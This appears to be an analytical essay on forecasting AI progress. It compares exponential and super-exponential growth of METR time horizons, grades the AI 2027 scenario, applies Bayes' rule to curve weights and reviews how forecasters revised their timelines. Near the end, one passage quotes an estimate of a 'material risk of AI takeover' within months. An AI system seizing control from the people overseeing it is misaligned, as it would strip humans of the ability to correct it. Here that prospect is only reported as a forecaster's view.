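The superhuman coder is the harder milestone because it also has to be much faster and cheaper than people. The difference between the first two rows therefore understates how far the forecasters pushed back their expected dates in 2025.

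The two revisions had different causes. The AI Futures Project says that in 2025, improvements to its forecasting model changed its views more than new evidence did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the later revision, giving Kokotajlo's dates and saying that Lifland's had shifted by a similar amount. Lifland's dates come from the website AI Productivity, which lists METR's newer task suite and the results of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the reasons for the revision. The group now estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

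These reasons mostly concern how high the horizon already was and how steeply it was rising, so they would also shorten a forecast based on an exponential. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter noted that the forecasters' dates now lay between their original ones and those of late 2025. The forecasters' move back towards their original dates therefore isn't evidence that the original curve had the right shape.

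The next revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project said it was somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved. The update describes the use of METR's horizon as a feature of the original model, and its full title mentions uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work) and revenue. This suggests the group now also relies on other measures, which could make its dates less sensitive to $d$.

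### What the record can test

The authors also graded the AI 2027 scenario against what had happened. They first estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised the figure to about 75%, and then gave a range of 70–90%. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress held constant at 65% of the scenario's pace, they would arrive about a year later than that, and at 90%, less than three months later.

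Progress can fall behind a forecast even if the forecast is right that growth is super-exponential. Suppose progress followed the original super-exponential curve at 65% of its speed. The first doubling would take 6.9 months instead of 4.5, and each later one would still take 10% less time than the last. After a year the horizon would have grown 3.5-fold, the same as on an exponential that doubles every 6.6 months. After three years it would have grown 125-fold on the slower super-exponential curve and 43-fold on the exponential. Grading the forecast after one year therefore wouldn't distinguish the two curves, or rule out an exponential that bends upwards later.

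The rise in the grades is just as hard to interpret. If the grades are averages since April 2025, progress must have been closer to the scenario's pace in 2026 than in 2025. Keeping up with the scenario would be impressive because the scenario itself accelerates, but a single upward trend break or a correction to measurements that had been too low would also have brought events closer to the forecast.

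METR's chart allows a more direct test of the first AI 2027 method. The table extends the method's two main curves from 15 minutes in March 2025, without any speed-up from AI's help with research. It also includes a steeper exponential, with a doubling time chosen in hindsight.

| 80% horizon | August 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 32 min | 1.9 h | 4.7 h | 30 h |
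| Super-exponential, first doubling 4.5 months | 33 min | 2.4 h | 9.2 h | 540 h |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 39 min | 3.1 h | 9.7 h | 98 h |
| Measured or estimated | 26 min | at least 3 h | about 9 h | |

The August 2025 figure is METR's result for GPT-5. The April 2026 figure is a fifth of Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. The last figure is the benchmark-based estimate that Naam compared with OpenAI's own research tasks.

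By October 2026 the super-exponential curve fit this measure well, after starting too high. The steeper exponential fit equally well, and even the slower one was too low by only a factor of two, which is within measurement error. The good fit also holds only for benchmark tasks. Naam estimates that the scenario was far too high for real requests inside OpenAI.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another author of AI 2027, cited new METR results as evidence for the forecast because they seemed to follow the scenario's super-exponential curve. After titotal questioned the chart, the authors agreed that its curve hadn't come from their model, and they later found a coding error in it. The curve was higher for 2025 than a typical run of the model, so the new results compared more favorably with the actual forecast than the chart implied. But the authors conceded that the results were mostly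 evidence about how fast the horizon was doubling, and showed little about whether doubling times were getting shorter.

By October 2027 the curves in the table should be far enough apart to distinguish. The super-exponential one would show a horizon of more than three working months, over five times as high as the steeper exponential. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he worried METR might have given up measuring horizons by October 2027, because tasks of that length cost so much to build and time.

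## How do different weights change predictions for 2027 and 2028?

Most forecasters give some probability to each of several growth curves. Doubling the weight on super-exponential growth can double the chance of an extreme result in 2027 and 2028 while leaving the median forecast unchanged. An illustrative example with three curves shows how these weights change a forecast.

### Three curves from one starting point

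All three curves start at the end of April 2026 with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. On the slowed curve, the horizon doubles every seven months, close to its average pace since 2019. On the steady curve, it doubles every four months, roughly its pace since 2024. On the super-exponential curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

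The end of 2027 comes 20 months after the start. For the two exponential curves, we divide 20 by the doubling time to get the number of doublings:

$$16 \times 2^{20/7} \approx 116 \text{ hours}, \qquad 16 \times 2^{20/4} = 512 \text{ hours}.$$

On the super-exponential curve, the first $n$ doublings take $40(1-0.9^n)$ months. By the end of 2027, after 20 months, $0.9^n$ is 0.5, so $n$ is about 6.58 and the horizon is about 1,530 hours. By the end of 2028, after 32 months, $0.9^n$ is 0.2 and $n$ is about 15.3.

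| 50% horizon in hours | April 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | April 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 53 | 116 | 380 | 565 |
| Steady | 128 | 512 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Super-exponential | 167 | 1,530 | 635,000 | 61 million |

After one year, the highest figure is about three times the lowest. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring a single model, as METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six. The choice of curve therefore matters little for one-year predictions, but after three years the highest figure is more than 100,000 times the lowest.

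The curves differ much less in when they reach a given length than in the length they reach by a given date. The super-exponential curve reaches 1,000 hours in November 2027, the steady one in April 2028 and the slowed one in October 2029.

The figure of 635,000 hours suggests that the formula has been extended too far. It equals 317 working years, and nobody has timed a person on a task that long. By then the next doubling would take 24 days, less time than companies usually need to train and test a new model. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a 5% reduction, the horizon at the end of 2028 would be about 15,900 hours, and with 15% it would have become infinite in July 2028. At most, the curve supports the prediction that the horizon at the end of 2028 will be longer than any project we could use as a test.

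Even the exponential curves are doubtful that far out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending them much beyond one working month (167 hours), because by then AI would be automating significant parts of AI research, and because growth in computing power might slow around 2030. The steady curve passes one working month in mid-2027.

### Combining the curves

Suppose one forecaster gives the slowed, steady and super-exponential curves weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, and another gives them 20%, 40% and 40%.

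| | Weights 30/50/20 | Weights 20/40/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, end of 2027 | 512 hours | 512 hours |
| Mean, end of 2027 | 597 hours | 840 hours |
| Chance of over 1,000 hours by the end of 2027 | 20% | 40% |
| Median, end of 2028 | 4,096 hours | 4,096 hours |
| Mean, end of 2028 | 129,000 hours | 256,000 hours |
| Chance of over 1,000 hours by the end of 2028 | 70% | 80% |

Both distributions have the same median because the halfway point of each falls on the steady curve. The median would stay there until the weight on super-exponential growth passed 50%, when the median for the end of 2028 would jump from 4,096 hours to 635,000. If a forecaster reports only the median, readers can therefore miss a large change in the weights or mistake a small change for a large one.

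Means have a worse problem, because one curve can dominate them. With the first set of weights, the super-exponential curve supplies 98% of the mean for the end of 2028, although it has only a fifth of the weight. The resulting 129,000 hours is far from all three curves. If that curve had become infinite by then, any weight on it, even one in a million, would make the mean infinite. Averaging doublings instead of hours gives 5,500 hours for the first forecaster and 19,000 for the second, which are at least usable.

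Only the super-exponential curve passes 1,000 hours by the end of 2027, so if the curves had no error, a forecaster's probability of that outcome would equal the weight they give that curve. If every figure could easily be off by a factor of two (one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale), the chance of passing 1,000 hours by then would be 17% on the steady curve and 73% on the super-exponential one. The two forecasters would then give 23% and 36%, instead of 20% and 40%.

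The example also leaves out a lasting upward trend break. METR's assessment of Anthropic could mean that the horizon now doubles every 2.3 months. At that pace from April 2026, it would reach about 6,600 hours by the end of 2027, four times the super-exponential figure. The super-exponential curve would not overtake it until 2028. A horizon of 1,000 hours in 2027 would therefore be strong evidence of fast growth, but it wouldn't show that doubling times were still shrinking.

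### How evidence should move the weights

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, where

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{finding if growth is super-exponential})}{P(\text{finding if it is not})}.$$

A 20% weight on super-exponential growth means odds of 1 to 4. If a finding is three times as likely under super-exponential growth as under either alternative, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The weight on the slowed curve falls from 30% to 21%, and on the steady curve from 50% to 36%. These are almost the second forecaster's weights, so a single finding of that strength would account for nearly all of the difference between the two forecasters.

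METR's November 2026 assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is an obvious candidate for such a finding. The ratio would be three if a result like METR's had a 60% chance under super-exponential growth and a 20% chance otherwise. But catching up with competitors, one unusually large training run, a stretched scale or a single trend break could also have produced a similar result. If those possibilities raise the 20% to 30%, the ratio drops to two and the new weight is 33%.

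The forecasters who most expected super-exponential growth didn't expect this result either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. A result that is unlikely under one hypothesis can still support it if the result is even less likely under the alternatives. But when a result is unlikely under every hypothesis considered, it also becomes more probable that the measurement is wrong or that a hypothesis is missing.

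The trend break is one such missing hypothesis. Suppose the first forecaster moves 10 of the 50 percentage points on the steady curve to a lasting upward break, and METR's result is three times as likely after a break as on the slowed or steady curve. The weight on the break then rises from 10% to 19%, and the weight on super-exponential growth rises from 20% to 38%. Both weights rise by the same factor, so the result doesn't help distinguish a break from super-exponential growth.

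Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so readers also have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, but Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that it still led METR to take the doubling more seriously. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that critics of the benchmark scores overlook METR's main reasons, because the scores are only the unredacted part of the evidence. Rodriguez also reports that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems, so the scores may miss some of the progress.

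Other evidence from the same month counts against super-exponential growth, mainly OpenAI's nearly unchanged rate of progress and its agents' poor results on everyday requests. If those findings are 1.5 times as likely without super-exponential growth, they reduce a likelihood ratio from 3 to 2. For someone who has seen only the public evidence, a combined ratio of between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, which would raise a weight of 20% to between 27% and 43%. A METR employee who saw the full report could reasonably use a higher ratio.

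Several well-known forecasters announced shorter timelines within days of METR's report, but most of them were reacting to that report, so treating their agreement as a second finding would largely count the same evidence twice. Someone who did this with a likelihood ratio of three would go from 43% to 69%. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, made a more independent check. He looked at public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced.

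Anthropic's statements about its own safety threshold are weaker evidence than they seem. Rodriguez reports that the company said in its latest IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold for a doubled pace of progress. The threshold covers the pace Anthropic expects as well as the pace it has observed, so the statement is partly a forecast.

### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

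Her argument starts with how much AI must be helping researchers. Because the growth of compute hasn't accelerated, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour:

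$$\text{speed-up of algorithms} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up of labour}}.$$

A two- to threefold speed-up of algorithms then requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. They need even more help to keep up the pace as the easy ideas run out, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

This agreement is weaker support than it appears. If labour counts for a third of research effort instead of half, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending, the square becomes a cube and the required speed-up is eight- to 27-fold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. METR considers the poll behind the twelvefold gain very weak evidence.

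In Rodriguez's scenario, AI's help keeps growing. Two years' worth of progress, which has just taken one year, could next take six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the one-year interval began in October 2025, the intervals would add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, and the formula would reach infinity in October 2027. This is the hyperbolic growth described in the first section, with $d$ = 0.5.

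That value of $d$ rests on a single observation. Two years of progress used to take two years and then took one, and the extrapolation assumes that the next interval will halve as well. If each interval were 10% shorter than the last instead of 50%, growth would still be hyperbolic, but the formula would reach infinity in October 2035. If the pace stayed at its doubled level, progress would not run away, but Anthropic would still make about 4.3 years' worth of historical progress between October 2026 and the end of 2028.

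The condition in Cotra's claim therefore matters more than the ten or the twelve. If METR is right about the doubling, her argument makes a good case that researchers already get a great deal of help. But for her date within a year to hold, each round of improvement must also increase that help enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and METR's data cover only one round. Tom Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues list among their methods, likewise gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress sustains itself.

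### How other forecasters changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Todd notes that when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in the spring, Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.6. In Redwood Research's post on that survey, he wrote that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines. His later revision is more informative than most because he had said what evidence would change his forecast before it arrived. He now says he was seriously wrong and calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

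Shlegeris gives superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within the next year. Of the three curves, this implies a heavy weight on super-exponential growth. If superintelligence that soon requires such growth, his weight on it must be at least a third, and it must be two thirds if only half of the super-exponential futures produce superintelligence within the year.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes his conclusion that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Todd had been sceptical of Anthropic staff's claims about their productivity because software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The share of work that Claude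 leads avoids that bias, though it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Lifland and colleagues made the most formal update, keeping only the existing simulations from their model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This applies Bayes' rule to thousands of curves instead of three. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of those simulations.

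The filter keeps only a small, unusual fraction of the original simulations, so its dates depend on a part of the model that nobody had had much reason to check. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Its simpler methods mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Much of the revision therefore comes from the faster recent pace, and a forecaster could accept the revision while doubting that growth is super-exponential.

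Earlier in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he moves his estimate to 2030 or sooner. He relies on METR's report and on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he expects to carry over to AI research because results can be checked in both fields. The argument from mathematics is partly separate from METR's report, but AI's weak research judgment, which OpenAI's staff and METR have both observed, counts against it.

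In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the dates a lot, as they do in the three-curve example.

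Two larger groups forecast much later dates, but both did so before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The figures below from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, date from 26 July 2026.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
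| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Shlegeris | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Greenblatt | Superintelligence | Much more likely than before within one to two years |
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
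| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 (median, if it arrives before 2100) |

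### Different weights or different milestones?

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences between the milestones. The two Metaculus dates are more than four years apart, even though they were recorded on the same day and the questions had similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900). The question with the later date requires much more, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Lifland and colleagues also forecast two milestones. The first, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached once a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human ones working without AI. The second, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is harder, so they give it a lower chance of arriving before 2028.

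The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is also demanding, because it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by years. The median of 2050 also leaves out the 20% chance that most of the panel will not agree before 2100 that such AI exists. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 years. Most of these experts probably gave far less weight to super-exponential growth than Lifland and his colleagues do, and the panel had not seen METR's report.

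Some terms are too vague to place on the map. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds it unclear whether the company meant the beginning or the middle of the range of abilities it described. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #194*). That risk depends on whether people keep control of the AI as well as on how capable it becomes.

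Even time horizon estimates are hard to compare when the success rate is unclear. Naam cites an estimate by Todd that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it doesn't clearly favour either the slowed curve, which is at 32 hours in late November 2026, or the steady one, which is at 54. If it is an 80% horizon, the 50% horizon would be around 150 to 200 hours, above all three curves, and the choice of success rate would matter more than the choice of curve. The 50% reading fits better with benchmark-based estimates, which put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about nine hours, compared with the 16 minutes that Naam finds on the company's real requests.

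Forecasters may also report different statistics or assume different conditions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027* because it was their most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because a milestone can arrive decades late but not decades early. Lifland and his colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes their dates earlier than those in a forecast that allows for one.

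Disagreements about the weights are clearest where the milestone and the evidence are the same. Mowshowitz discusses the same superhuman AI researcher as Lifland and colleagues, in the same month and with the same report in hand, but they fall on opposite sides of 50%. Their difference is much smaller than the gap between 2027 and 2050. The changes in Greenblatt's and Patel's views over 2026 must also come mostly from the weights, since each was judging the same thing before and after.

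### Observations that would separate the curves in 2027

The table shows the readings each curve implies. The ECI figures use Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The figures for OpenAI's own research requests start from the estimate of 2.2 hours in October 2026 and apply each curve's growth over the following year.

| Reading in 2027 | Slowed | Steady | Super-exponential |
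|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, end of June | 64 h | 181 h | 272 h |
| METR's 50% horizon, end of September | 86 h | 304 h | 610 h |
| Rise in the ECI, January to June | 4 points | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the ECI, July to December | 4 points | 7.5 points | 12 points |
| 50% horizon on OpenAI's requests, October | 7 h | 18 h | 39 h |

The slowed curve should stand out first. By June its horizon is about a third of the steady curve's, a gap that comparisons across several models could reveal. The steady and super-exponential curves differ by only a factor of 1.5 in June and 2 in September, so they will be hard to tell apart before the end of the year. METR will also need enough tasks of several hundred hours to measure such horizons.

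The ECI avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Over 2027, the curves imply gains of about 9, 15 and 22 points, which differ from each other by more than the three-point error in a typical score. The test works only if capability itself accelerates, not if long tasks merely need few extra skills.

A lasting trend break will be harder to rule out. After a break, the index gains the same number of points in each half-year. On the super-exponential curve, it gains about 10 points in the first half of 2027, 12 in the second, and 17 in the first half of 2028. The difference between 10 and 12 is too small to trust, so data from 2027 alone probably can't show whether the growth rate is still rising or rose only once. If the index also gains 10 or 11 points in early 2028, a single break becomes the better explanation.

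Measurements of OpenAI's own requests would test whether growth on benchmarks carries over to real work. If the horizon on these requests kept doubling every five months, as it has recently, it would reach about 12 hours in October 2027, between the slowed and steady curves. A horizon near 39 hours would be evidence against much of Naam's criticism, if OpenAI kept its methods and the mix of tasks the same.

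The feedback from AI research could be visible before it shows in the horizon. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to sustain itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that the gain per point must have been rising. Experiments that time researchers with and without AI could test this far better than staff polls. A result well above 15% per point would be strong evidence for super-exponential growth, even if the horizon were still close to the steady curve.

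OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that the company published this figure for its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure doesn't require timing humans or setting pass marks, so it avoids some of the problems with measuring performance on long tasks. But OpenAI's figures describe models before reinforcement learning, so they could miss an acceleration that came from that training.

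Deliberate delays will complicate all of these readings. A three-month pause would lower the steady curve to about 60% of its expected level. Observers would need to know when each model finished training and how long its developer had paused.

A 2027 without a superhuman AI researcher would count against the boldest forecasts, but less than many people will claim. Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while the other gave 5%. If none arrives and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, our trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 34%.
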